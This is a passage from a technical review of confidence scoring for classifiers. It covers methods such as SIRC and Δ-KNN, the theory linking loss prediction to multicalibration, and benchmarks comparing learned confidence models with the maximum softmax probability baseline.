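ViM is a poor choice for detecting mistakes because it includes Energy and leaves out MSP. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, its AUROC for mistakes was 80.6%, almost ten points below MSP's.

### SIRC keeps the softmax ranking for normal inputs

Xia and Bouganis designed their own combination, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), to avoid this loss. It starts with a score S₁ that detects mistakes, such as MSP, and uses a feature score S₂ only when S₂ is unusually low. The combined score is

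C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁)(1 + exp(−b[S₂ − a]))

where S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 for MSP. The constants come from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S₂ on familiar images: a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ. For an input whose S₂ is t standard deviations below the mean, S₂ = μ − tσ, so the exponent becomes t − 3. With MSP, the formula simplifies to

C = −(1 − MSP)(1 + e^(t−3))

The first factor is the usual softmax uncertainty, and the second increases it when the features are abnormal. At t = 0 the multiplier is 1.05, so a prediction with an MSP of 0.7 and normal features scores −0.3 × 1.05 = −0.315. The table shows how the score of a prediction with an MSP of 0.9 changes as its features become less normal.

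| Standard deviations below the mean, t | Multiplier | SIRC score at MSP 0.9 | Rank against MSP 0.7 with normal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | −0.105 | Above |
| 3 | 2.00 | −0.200 | Above |
| 4 | 3.72 | −0.372 | Below |
| 5 | 8.39 | −0.839 | Below |

The order reverses at about 3.8 standard deviations. Few familiar images have features that abnormal, so SIRC mostly keeps MSP's ranking of them.

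Adding the scores changes the ranking of familiar images much more than SIRC does. Suppose the combined score is MSP − 0.05t. Like SIRC, it ranks an MSP of 0.9 at t = 5 below an MSP of 0.7 at t = 0. But if one familiar image has an MSP of 0.95 at t = 1 and another has an MSP of 0.94 at t = −1, the sum gives them 0.90 and 0.99, reversing their order because of ordinary variation in the features. SIRC gives them −0.057 and −0.061 and keeps the order. Since S₂ is unrelated to mistakes on familiar images, these reversals only add noise to the ranking. A smaller weight would add less noise but also make the sum less sensitive to unfamiliar images.

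Multiplying the scores makes the ranking depend on where the zero of S₂ lies. With MSPs of 0.9 and 0.7 and feature scores S₂ of 5 and 10, the products are 4.5 and 7, so the second input ranks higher. Adding 100 to both feature scores changes the products to 94.5 and 77, so the first input ranks higher. If S₂ is negative, as it is for SIRC's version of the residual, and two inputs have the same S₂, multiplication gives the input with the higher MSP the lower rank.

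Combining MSP with the residual in SIRC raised the mean AUROC on unfamiliar images from 91.0% to 92.6%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 43.3% to 35.0%, while the share of mistakes that passed stayed at 52.1%. With the negative entropy of the softmax in place of MSP, the share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 38.2% to 30.1%.

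Almost two thirds of the average AUROC gain with MSP came from random noise, one of the nine image sets. The average gain over the other eight was only about 0.6 points. AUROC did not improve on images from other ImageNet classes similar to the 200 familiar ones, which may be the more realistic test for many applications. SIRC did little harm where it did not help. Adding the residual lowered the AUROC on the colonoscopy frames by only 0.2 points, even though the residual alone did worse than guessing on them.

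SIRC also has little effect on almost certain predictions. An input with an MSP of 0.9999 ranks below one with an MSP of 0.7 and a normal feature score only if its own feature score is at least about 11 standard deviations below the mean. If the MSP rounds to 1, the SIRC score is 0, the highest possible, whatever the features are.

### Comparing distances to right and wrong predictions

SIRC's feature scores measure whether an input looks normal. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, instead measure whether its features are closer to those of inputs the classifier previously got right or to those of inputs it got wrong. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. By the lemma, accepting an input when p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a threshold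 lets through the fewest wrong predictions of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones.

By Bayes' rule, this ratio gives the odds that the classifier is right:

P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = [p_c(x) / p_w(x)] · [P(right) / P(wrong)]

The last factor is the same for every input, so ranking by the ratio gives the same order as ranking by the probability that the classifier is right. A confidence model trained on right/wrong labels also estimates that probability. The lemma therefore leaves the goal unchanged, but it suggests estimating the two densities separately.

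One of Heng and Soh's two methods, Δ-KNN, does this with nearest neighbours. Let u be the distance from an input's features to the k-th nearest example that the classifier got right, and v the distance to the k-th nearest that it got wrong. In d dimensions, the estimated density of N examples at that point is proportional to k/(N·uᵈ), so

log(p_c / p_w) ≈ d · log(v/u) + constant

The score is log(v/u). It is 0.69 if the mistakes are twice as far away as the successes and −0.69 if they are half as far away. In practice, Heng and Soh average the logarithms of the distances to the k nearest neighbours, with k between 25 and 50. Their other method, Δ-MDS, compares Mahalanobis distances to the class averages of right and wrong examples.

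They then add the logit margin (the gap between the two largest logits), scaled so that neither score dominates. They prove that the sum is optimal if the true densities are products of the densities behind the two scores. A real network may not meet this condition, so the support for using the sum comes from experiments.

The tests covered ImageNet and variants such as sketches and corrupted photographs, which keep the same kinds of class but change how the images look. The table gives the mean area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100, where lower is better. EVA, unlike CLIP, is a supervised classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The columns average different sets of images, so results can't be compared across columns.

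| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 8.43 | 5.43 |
| Logit margin | 5.67 | 4.11 |
| Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance | 9.83 | 5.56 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.89 | 4.31 |
| Δ-MDS | 6.50 | 4.18 |
| Δ-KNN and margin | 5.01 | 4.00 |
| Δ-MDS and margin | 5.12 | 3.86 |
| SIRC | 14.8 | 5.87 |

The best combination was considerably better than MSP for both classifiers, but replacing MSP with the logit margin accounted for more than 80% of the improvement. The margin requires no training and no access to the features. Separating examples the classifier got right from those it got wrong made the distances much more useful, but neither distance method alone beat the margin.

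Other pairs on CLIP support the idea that the two scores need to come from different signals. Adding MSP to the margin barely helped (5.61), and combining the two distance methods gave 6.16, worse than Δ-KNN alone. On written product reviews, the gain was small, with 11.9 for the best combination and 12.2 for MSP.

SIRC did worse than MSP on both classifiers. The images' changed appearance cannot fully explain this, because CLIP also did worse with SIRC on ordinary ImageNet photographs, scoring 16.3 compared with 9.08 for MSP. Heng and Soh do not explain the result. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so its feature scores may not behave as SIRC's fixed settings assume. A builder should therefore check SIRC on familiar images before relying on its good results elsewhere.

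### An invoice reader with six models

A learned combination can be worthwhile when a company has many labelled examples and manual checks are expensive. *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen, 2023) describes such a case at Basware, a Finnish software company. Its system uses six image models to find information on invoices. For each field, such as the tax or the total, every model produces a heatmap of where the field is likely to be. An invoice can skip manual inspection only if the system is confident enough about five important fields.

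The existing confidence score was a heuristic based on the heat in these maps. Kivimäki and colleagues left the six models unchanged and added a confidence model that works in three stages.

1. For each field, a convolutional network takes the six heatmaps and learns to predict whether the system read the field correctly. Its last hidden layer provides 24 features.
2. Boosted trees combine these with 21 statistics of the heatmaps and six statistics that the system already produced. This makes 51 numbers per field, or 255 per invoice. The trees predict whether all five fields are right.
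3. A calibration function with three parameters turns the output into a probability.

The second stage processes all the fields together because errors on the same invoice are not independent. The convolutional networks alone could assess only one field at a time, and their accuracy was between 80% and 90% for three of the five fields.

Of about 240,000 invoices, 40% went to the convolutional networks, 40% to the trees, 10% to calibration and 10% to testing. AUROC rose from 0.795 with the old score to 0.911 with the confidence model. At the precision Basware required, the share of invoices that could skip inspection rose from 65.6% to 73.2%. The confidence model takes about 0.1 seconds per invoice, and training took less than a day on one graphics card.

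The study has no ablation, so it is unclear whether the latent features were necessary. Boosted trees using only the existing statistics might have achieved much of the gain. The data contained only single-page invoices and covered every layout the system recognised but no others, so the results may not hold for new layouts. The labels also contained human errors. Kivimäki and colleagues suggest checking invoices that have high confidence but are marked wrong, since the system may have read some of them correctly.

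### Learned and fixed combinations

Fixed combinations need less data because the designer has already decided how the signals should interact. The table compares the methods.

| Combination | Data for fitting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | Familiar images without labels | Ranks ordinary mistakes poorly |
| SIRC | Familiar images without labels | Depends on how the feature score varies on familiar images |
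| Δ-KNN and margin | Labelled images, including mistakes | Needs examples of mistakes near new ones |
| White-box probes | 20,000 labelled images, including those for tuning | Gained nothing over MSP with clean labels |
| Basware's confidence model | About 216,000 labelled invoices | Untested on new layouts |

Heng and Soh measured how much data their methods need on ImageNet with CLIP. With 0.1% of the training images, about one per class, combining Δ-KNN with the margin scored 4.81, barely better than the margin alone at 4.83. The combined score improved to 4.58 with 1% of the images and 4.17 with 10%. Δ-MDS needs more data because it estimates an average for every class. With 1% of the images, combining it with the margin scored 10.5, much worse than the margin alone.

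Adding inputs can also make a learned combination worse. With clean labels, Chen and colleagues' logistic regression scored 0.88 using all the probes and 0.91 using only the softmax output. Chen and colleagues tried a penalty that favours using few inputs but could not explain the drop.

A learned combination trained only on familiar images may also fail to use a signal that could help with unfamiliar ones, such as the feature norm. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, the feature norm was useless for detecting mistakes on familiar images, so a logistic regression trained on them would give it a weight near zero. In Chen and colleagues' results with clean labels, the hidden layers did not improve the OOD result either, which fits this pattern.

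SIRC offers one way to combine the two approaches. It accepts any bounded score as S₁, so a builder can replace MSP with a learned probability that the classifier is right and use the residual as S₂. The builder should first test the learned score on unfamiliar images, because a model that reads the features may give such images high confidence.

### The ablation to run

An ablation removes inputs one at a time to find out which ones matter. Logits, predicted class and features can form seven sets of inputs, but none of these studies tests the predicted class as a separate input. To compare the sets fairly, a builder would need to train the same kind of confidence model on each one, with the same examples and the same tuning effort.

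| Inputs | Compare with | What a higher AUROC suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | MSP | The other logits, or their overall size, are useful |
| Class | Guessing (0.5) | Accuracy differs between predicted classes |
| Features | Logits | The final layer discards useful information |
| Logits and class | Logits | Similar logits mean different accuracies in different classes |
| Logits and features | Logits | The features add something |
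| Class and features | Features | The model could not easily recover the class from the features |
| All three | Best pair | The third signal is worth including |

The logits should be sorted by size, because in class order the position of the largest one reveals the predicted class, and the "logits" row would then test both signals. The ablation should be run with both logistic regression and boosted trees, since a small confidence model may be unable to compute the logits or class from the features. If a signal helps only the logistic regression, it probably repeats information from the other inputs in a form that is easier to use.

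Two further comparisons help explain a gain from the features. In the first, the builder shuffles the features among examples with the same predicted class and retrains the confidence model. This keeps the number of inputs and any information about the class but breaks the link between the features and the individual image, so any gain that remains did not come from that image's features. In the second, the builder trains a new final layer on the confidence model's examples and uses its MSP as a score. If this works as well as the full confidence model, the gain may come from the additional labelled data.

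Each set of inputs needs two results, one for how well it separates correct predictions from mistakes and one for how well it separates correct predictions from unfamiliar images. A single pooled AUROC would depend on how many unfamiliar images the builder included, and could hide a decline in detecting ordinary mistakes. The same design works for language models, with hidden states in place of penultimate features.

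## When a confidence model can beat the classifier's own estimate

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a confidence model benefited from reading the hidden layers when many training labels were wrong, but not when they were clean. A result in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the difference. The paper proves that, with one exception, a second model can predict a two-class classifier's losses better than the classifier's own probabilities do only if those probabilities contain systematic errors. The second model's output then shows how to correct them.

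### The loss that a probability implies

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to class 1, and let the label y be 1 or 0. With squared loss, the loss on one input is (y − p)². If p is the true chance of class 1, the average loss is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The self-entropy estimate, H(p), is 0.16 for p = 0.8 and requires no labels or training. For cross-entropy loss, H(p) is instead the Shannon entropy of the two probabilities. For a confidence model that predicts whether the classifier is right or wrong, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the self-entropy baseline as the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 1 − MSP.

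A loss predictor is a confidence model that tries to improve on H(p). Gollakota and colleagues define three levels according to what it reads:

1. A prediction-only loss predictor reads p.
2. An input-aware one also reads the input features on which the classifier trained.
3. A representation-aware one reads a further representation of the input. This can be internal, such as the penultimate features z, or external, such as another network's features or a doctor's notes.

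A black-box confidence model is at the first level and a white-box one is at the third. A large enough input-aware model could run its own copy of the classifier and compute z, so the second and third levels differ mainly when the confidence model is small.

If ℓ is the actual loss and L the predicted one, the loss predictor's advantage is

E[(ℓ − H(p))²] − E[(ℓ − L)²]

where E is the average over inputs and labels. The advantage is positive if L is closer to the actual losses than H(p) is.

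### Why only the classifier's errors are left to predict

For a given p, the loss has only two possible values, ℓ(0, p) and ℓ(1, p). Let D = ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p). The actual loss is ℓ(0, p) + yD. The self-entropy estimate has p in place of y, so it is ℓ(0, p) + pD. The actual loss minus the estimate is (y − p)D.

Squared loss and cross-entropy are proper losses, which means that their average is lowest when the classifier reports the true probability. For a proper loss, D equals H′(p), the slope of H at p. This gives the identity on which the theorem rests:

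ℓ − H(p) = (y − p)H′(p)

With squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p. At p = 0.8, this derivative is −0.6 and the estimated loss is 0.16. If y = 1, the loss is 0.04, which is 0.12 below the estimate, matching (1 − 0.8) × (−0.6) = −0.12. If y = 0, the loss is 0.64, which is 0.48 above the estimate.

Since p determines H′(p), y − p is the only unknown on the right-hand side. A model that predicts the loss better than H(p) must therefore have learned a pattern in the classifier's errors.

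### Two groups with the same probability

Suppose a classifier gives every input a probability of 0.8, but the inputs belong to two equally large groups with different rates of class 1.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True rate of class 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Self-entropy estimate | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| True expected loss | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
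| Expected loss after correction | 0.0475 | 0.2275 | 0.1375 |

A prediction-only model cannot distinguish the groups, so the best it can do is predict 0.16 for both. A model that reads the group can predict 0.07 for one and 0.25 for the other. Each of these differs from 0.16 by 0.09, so reading the group reduces the squared error of the loss prediction by 0.09² = 0.0081, from 0.0576 to 0.0495. This 14% reduction is modest, and the remaining error is due to chance in the labels.

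The same two predictions are enough to correct the classifier. Solving the identity for the true rate gives

corrected p = p + (L − H(p)) / H′(p)

For group A, this is 0.8 + (−0.09)/(−0.6) = 0.95, and for group B it is 0.65. The classifier's average squared loss drops from 0.16 to 0.1375.

Both corrected probabilities are above 0.5, so the predicted classes do not change and accuracy stays at 80%. The correction does improve the confidence score. The original MSP is the same for every input and has an AUROC of 0.50, while the corrected MSP has an AUROC of 0.73. A correction can also improve the labels. If the classifier gave everyone 0.65 and the true rates were 0.95 and 0.35, the correction would change the label for group B and raise accuracy from 65% to 80%.

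The original and corrected classifiers are both perfectly calibrated, although the corrected one is clearly better. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses this weakness of calibration to motivate a stronger condition, multicalibration.

### The theorem in both directions

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. It requires probabilities to be calibrated overall and within every group in a large collection. The general version replaces groups with a weight c between −1 and 1, which can depend on any signal the confidence model reads. The size of a violation is |E[c(y − p)]|, where y is the actual outcome and p is the predicted probability. With a weight of 1 for group A and −1 for group B, the violation is 0.15.

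For a set F of loss predictors, the theorem uses weights of the form (f − H(p))H′(p), where f is a loss predictor in F. It states that

½ · (largest advantage in F) ≤ largest violation ≤ √(largest advantage in F′)

where F′ also contains mixtures of H(p) with the members of F.

The first inequality leads from an advantage to a violation. Let δ = L − H(p) be the amount by which the loss predictor departs from the self-entropy estimate. Substituting the identity into the definition of advantage and expanding the squares gives

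advantage = 2E[δH′(p)(y − p)] − E[δ²]

The last term can only reduce the advantage, so the first term must be at least as large as the advantage. The violation for the weight δH′(p) is half the first term, so it is at least half the advantage. The weight is zero wherever the two loss estimates agree, so only inputs where they disagree contribute to the violation.

The second inequality leads from a violation to an advantage. Suppose that the weight built from some f has E[c(y − p)] = β. Using f directly as the loss predictor might overshoot, so the proof takes only a small step towards it:

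L = H(p) + β(f − H(p))

The advantage of this L is 2β² − β²E[(f − H(p))²]. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expectation is at most 1, so the advantage is at least β². A violation of 0.01 therefore guarantees an advantage of only 0.0001, which would be hard to detect in a small test set.

The inequalities apply at each of the three levels. If a confidence model that reads only the prediction beats the classifier's own estimate, the classifier is miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. An advantage for a model that reads penultimate-layer features means that the miscalibration depends on those features.

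### The exception at one half

At p = 1/2, the slope of H for squared loss is zero and the loss is 0.25 for either label, so nothing can predict the loss better than H(p), even if the true rate of class 1 is 0.9. The advantage over H(p) also shrinks near this point. If the two groups' rates were 0.15 above and below a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.8, the advantage would be 0.000225, 36 times smaller. Cross-entropy has the same exception at p = 1/2.

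Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses whose exceptions fall at different probabilities. For instance, adding 0.5 to the squared loss whenever y = 1 moves the exception to p = 0.75, where the loss is 0.5625 for either label.

The exception in two-class problems also applies to ConfidNet's target, the true-class probability, which is 0.5 for either label when p = 0.5. It does not apply to a right/wrong target, because whether a prediction is correct always depends on y. With the right/wrong target, D is 1 or −1 at every p, and the advantage in the two-group example is 0.15² = 0.0225.

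### Advantage without better ranking

A confidence model can have an advantage without ranking inputs better than the classifier does. Suppose a classifier gives every input 0.95 but is right on only 80% of them. Its self-entropy estimate of its error rate is 0.05. A confidence model that always predicts 0.20 has an advantage of 0.0225, the same as in the two-group example with the right/wrong label, but it can't rank the inputs because it gives them all the same score. The builder should therefore recalibrate the classifier's probabilities before measuring the advantage.

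A gain in AUROC over the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) is stronger evidence if it exceeds sampling error, because it shows that the confidence model uses information MSP leaves out. If MSP already equalled the probability of being right given everything the confidence model reads, no score based on those signals could rank predictions better.

Rabanser and Papernot try to connect the two measures with a bound. Their ranking error is the accuracy a system loses, at a given coverage, by not accepting the inputs most likely to be right. They state that it is at most √(2 · advantage) at every coverage, but their proof omits a factor that grows as coverage falls. Suppose a classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.505, and is always right on 1% of inputs and right half the time on the rest. At 1% coverage, random selection has an accuracy of 50.5% and perfect selection 100%,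 a difference of 49.5 points. The largest possible advantage is about 0.0025, so the stated bound is about 7 points. Dividing the advantage by the coverage corrects the bound for a system that accepts inputs in order of MSP. A system with a small advantage can therefore still have a large ranking error at low coverage.

### When the classifier can improve

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that correcting a violation of size β can reduce the classifier's squared loss by at least β². The correction adds a multiple of the weight c to each probability and keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the two-group example, β is 0.15, and the loss falls by exactly 0.15² = 0.0225.

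A confidence head that clearly outperforms the classifier's own estimate is a sign that the classifier can still be improved. Gollakota and colleagues apply this point to networks in which a loss-predicting head is trained alongside the classifier, such as Yoo and Kweon's. At the end of training, either the head has little advantage or the classifier's probabilities are not optimal. The head may still have been useful earlier in training, by revealing inputs on which the probabilities were wrong.

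The corrected classifier is larger than the original because it contains both the original network and the confidence model. If it gives better confidence estimates, that does not prove the original architecture could have done better by itself. Błasiok and colleagues note that even the best logistic regression for a problem may not be calibrated.

The extra size usually matters less for large networks. Błasiok and colleagues consider networks of n nodes and auditors of k nodes that detect violations. If a network has a violation above √α, attaching the auditor that detects it adds k + 2 nodes and lowers the loss by at least α. The loss starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so this can keep happening only a limited number of times. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, a network with the lowest possible loss for its size therefore has no violation above √α. With k = 100 and α =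 0.01, there are at most 10,200 exceptional sizes, and at every other size the largest violation in such a network is at most 0.1.

This fits the lack of gain in Chen and colleagues' experiment with clean labels, but the guarantee concerns the lowest loss on the true distribution. A network trained on limited data may be far from that minimum, especially if many labels are wrong. Błasiok and colleagues also say that their result does not apply to particular training algorithms.

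### Correcting a face classifier from its features

*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) used an auditor to correct a classifier that labelled faces as male or female, trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The auditor was a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, that learned to predict the classifier's errors from image features. After each round, the method adjusted the classifier's probabilities and fitted the auditor again. It stopped after seven rounds on one collection of faces and five on another.

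The table gives error rates in percent. Men made up 79% of the first collection. The second was more balanced but small, with 855 people for auditing and 415 for testing. The autoencoder is a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images.

| Classifier | First set, all | First set, women | First set, men | Second set, all | Second set, dark-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.4 | 23.1 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 39.8 |
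| Corrected, last-layer features | 4.9 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 13.6 |
| Corrected, second-to-last-layer features | 4.5 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 17.0 |
| Corrected, autoencoder features | 4.9 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Last two layers retrained | 3.8 | 11.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 6.8 |

Kim and colleagues report an overall error of 4.1% with autoencoder features on the first set, but their figures for women and men imply the 4.9% shown in the table. They conclude that autoencoder features gave the best results. With the corrected figure, that is true only on the second set, where the error was 0.4 percentage points lower than with last-layer features, a difference of about two people.

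The classifier's own features contained enough information to remove much of its error on women, as expected from the theory if those features indicate where its probabilities are wrong. Retraining the last two layers on the same audit data worked better overall than this correction on both sets, and the correction at least tripled errors on men in the first set. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee for their method, but the guarantee allows a group's error rate to triple and then rise by a further margin.

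### More than two classes

With K classes, the classifier outputs a vector of probabilities π. *V-ECE* (2026) gives a general formula for proper losses, from which the identity becomes

ℓ − H(π) = ∇H(π) · (e − π)

Here e is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and ∇H is the gradient of H. Gollakota and colleagues state that many of their results extend to this case.

The link between predicting the loss and correcting the classifier is weaker with more than two classes. The classifier's probabilities for K classes can be wrong in K − 1 independent directions, but the expected loss depends on only one of them. Suppose the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the true rates are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The cross-entropy loss is the same whether the second or the third class is correct, so a loss predictor can't improve on the classifier's own estimate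 of its expected loss. Correcting the probabilities would still reduce the average loss from 0.64 to 0.50.

A confidence model trained on right/wrong labels may show that the predicted class is right 30% of the time instead of 60%, but its output doesn't indicate which other class should gain the missing 30 points. Dividing them among the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities still improves the average cross-entropy, but may not improve accuracy. With only two classes, the builder could improve accuracy by switching to the other label.

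*V-ECE* describes a related test for the prediction-only level. A second classifier learns to predict the label from the first classifier's probabilities, and the reduction in loss is an estimate of the first classifier's calibration error. The second classifier corrects all the probabilities at once, so the test can detect errors that a loss predictor would miss.

### How much advantage trained classifiers leave

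Gollakota and colleagues tested their theory on tabular data with several types of base classifier. Loss predictors improved more on the classifier's own estimate when its multicalibration error was larger, and they were more useful on subgroups where calibration was worse. The theorem predicts this pattern, so the experiments mainly show that an ordinary regression can find multicalibration violations in practice. All the loss predictors were input-aware, so the experiments do not show whether a classifier's internal features give an advantage.

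Rabanser and Papernot tested penultimate features. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on 80% of each training set and used the other 20% to train a small neural network to predict from the 512 features whether the classifier was wrong. They repeated this after every pass through the data, for four kinds of confidence score: MSP, MSP after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which adds an "abstain" class during training) and an ensemble of five networks.

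On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed during training for any of the four methods. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably for MSP, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed nearly constant for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On photographs of 196 types of car, it grew even more for both versions of MSP, grew somewhat for self-adaptive training, and stayed nearly constant for the ensemble. Since temperature scaling did not prevent the growth, simple overconfidence probably doesn't fully explain it.

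Rabanser and Papernot report only how much the small network's advantage has changed since the first pass, so the line could be flat even if the advantage was large from the start. Their conclusion that a classifier is "effectively oracle-optimal" when the small network cannot improve on it is therefore too strong. A better network might also succeed where this one failed. The small network was also trained on labels that the classifier had never seen, which may account for part of its advantage.

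Correction can also improve the probabilities of commercial models. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a boosted-tree method for this that Meta has applied to hundreds of its models. In live comparisons, it did significantly better on 24 of 27 models than Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the model's score. Platt scaling uses only that score, so these gains suggest that the additional features used by MCGrad mattered. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, the method improved log-loss for 88.7% of them.

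### Reasons to keep a separate model

A builder who finds that a confidence model has an advantage may still be unable to change the classifier, for instance because it is proprietary. In a two-class problem, this need not make the confidence score worse. If the corrected probabilities keep the same predicted classes, their MSP equals the confidence model's estimate that the classifier is right.

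The confidence model may also have information that the classifier never received. Gollakota and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier trained on data from many hospitals. One hospital may also have patients' histories and doctors' observations, but not the computing power to train its own version. Even a classifier that makes the best possible use of the X-rays can be miscalibrated given this extra information, and a simple confidence model may be enough to find the pattern in the miscalibration.

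Some tasks have no self-entropy estimate to compare against. An image segmentation network, for example, may output a mask without a probability distribution over possible masks, so its expected error can't be calculated from its output. A head that predicts the mask's quality supplies the missing estimate, but accurate predictions of quality do not imply that the masks themselves could be better.

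## Testing the confidence model against the softmax baseline

A confidence model has to beat the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) by enough to justify its labelled data, extra computation and upkeep. Papers that introduce these models often report such gains, but in independent benchmarks the gains have mostly been small or have disappeared on other datasets. Differences in how researchers run the comparison explain much of the disagreement.

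### What a fair comparison needs

A builder should compare the confidence model with MSP under these conditions before deploying it:

1. Every score judges the predictions of the same frozen classifier. A different classifier makes different errors, so it creates a different detection task.
2. The test examples play no part in training the classifier, fitting the confidence model or choosing its settings.
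3. The builder calculates MSP with enough numerical precision.
4. A black-box model of about the same size trains on the same examples as the white-box one, so that both benefit from the extra labels.
5. The builder repeats the fitting with at least five random seeds and reports the spread, not the best run.
6. The tests include changes that the system is likely to meet, such as a new hospital or a new camera, and the builder does not use these tests for tuning.

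With 50 errors in the test set, an AUROC near 90% has a standard error of roughly two percentage points, which is larger than many published gains. The difference between two scores on the same images is usually less noisy. The builder can estimate that noise by resampling the test set many times and calculating the difference each time. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* uses 500 resamples to compare methods.

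### Rounding errors in MSP

Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a two-class softmax returns exactly 1 once the logits differ by about 17. All predictions beyond that gap get the same confidence score. This happens at a gap of about 8 with 16-bit numbers and 37 with 64-bit numbers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports how this rounding affects MSP's AUROC, shown here in percent. BREEDS is a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes.

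| Classifier and dataset | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 69.3 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| Vision transformer, BREEDS | 72.7 | 88.9 | 94.4 |

The vision transformer is affected more because it is more confident. If MSP were computed in 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence model with an AUROC of 90% on the transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions would seem to beat it by four points, but would really be five points worse.

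Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax. A builder can also rank predictions by the log-odds of MSP, calculated directly from the logits as the largest logit minus log Σ exp(vⱼ), summed over the other classes. This gives the same order as exact MSP and avoids rounding high MSP values to 1.

### ConfidNet on six datasets

Jaeger and colleagues compared 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer. The scores included MSP, entropy, the largest logit, and versions that average 50 passes with dropout left on. The learned scores were ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers (which trains the classifier with an option to abstain) and DeVries and Taylor's confidence output. The vision transformer comparison also included the Mahalanobis distance.

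The six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), BREEDS, iWildCam (wildlife camera photographs) and CAMELYON (tissue slides). Jaeger and colleagues used ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, images from new places and images of entirely new classes. Most results are averages over five training runs.

No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across this range of failures. On everything except new classes, MSP or its dropout-averaged version was the best score or close to it. The largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance did best on new classes from very different datasets. The table compares ConfidNet with plain MSP on the convolutional networks. AUROC is in percent, and AURC (lower is better) is multiplied by 1,000.

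| Test images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AURC, MSP | AURC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 89.1 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 143 |
| iWildCam, new places | 90.3 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 144 |
| BREEDS | 93.8 | 93.8 | 8.19 | 8.30 |
| BREEDS, new varieties | 78.0 | 77.9 | 175 | 176 |
| CAMELYON | 89.2 | 95.6 | 10.1 | 5.04 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 71.2 | 73.6 | 143 | 132 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 88.9 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
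| CIFAR-100, new varieties | 77.1 | 78.4 | 230 | 232 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 5.62 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 86.5 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 88.8 |
| SVHN | 92.9 | 92.9 | 4.85 | 4.81 |

ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline in six of the 11 rows, but it was unreliable, scoring six points above the baseline on tissue slides and 18 below it on wildlife photographs. It trained on the wildlife photographs for only five passes through the data, plus three of fine-tuning. Short training cannot be the whole explanation for the low score, though, because ConfidNet trained for even less time on the tissue slides.

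The benchmark did not test ConfidNet on the vision transformer. It also did not include a black-box model trained on the same examples, so it is unclear whether ConfidNet's gain on the tissue slides came from the features or from training.

Using a better classifier often improved AURC more than using a better confidence score. On CIFAR-10, replacing the convolutional network with the vision transformer lowered MSP's AURC from 5.62 to 0.95, while replacing MSP with ConfidNet lowered AURC only to 5.32. On the wildlife photographs, however, MSP's AURC was worse with the transformer, at 86.1.

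### Nine scores on medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. The datasets contain images of colon tissue and kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs, at resolutions from 28×28 to 512×512 pixels. They trained each single-network model with five random seeds.

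The scores were MSP, ConfidNet and seven others:

- DOCTOR, which uses the sum of the squared softmax probabilities.
- Dropout averaging, the Laplace approximation and SWAG, which approximate a distribution over the network's weights.
- An ensemble of three networks.
- DUQ, a network that measures the distance from an input to each class centre.
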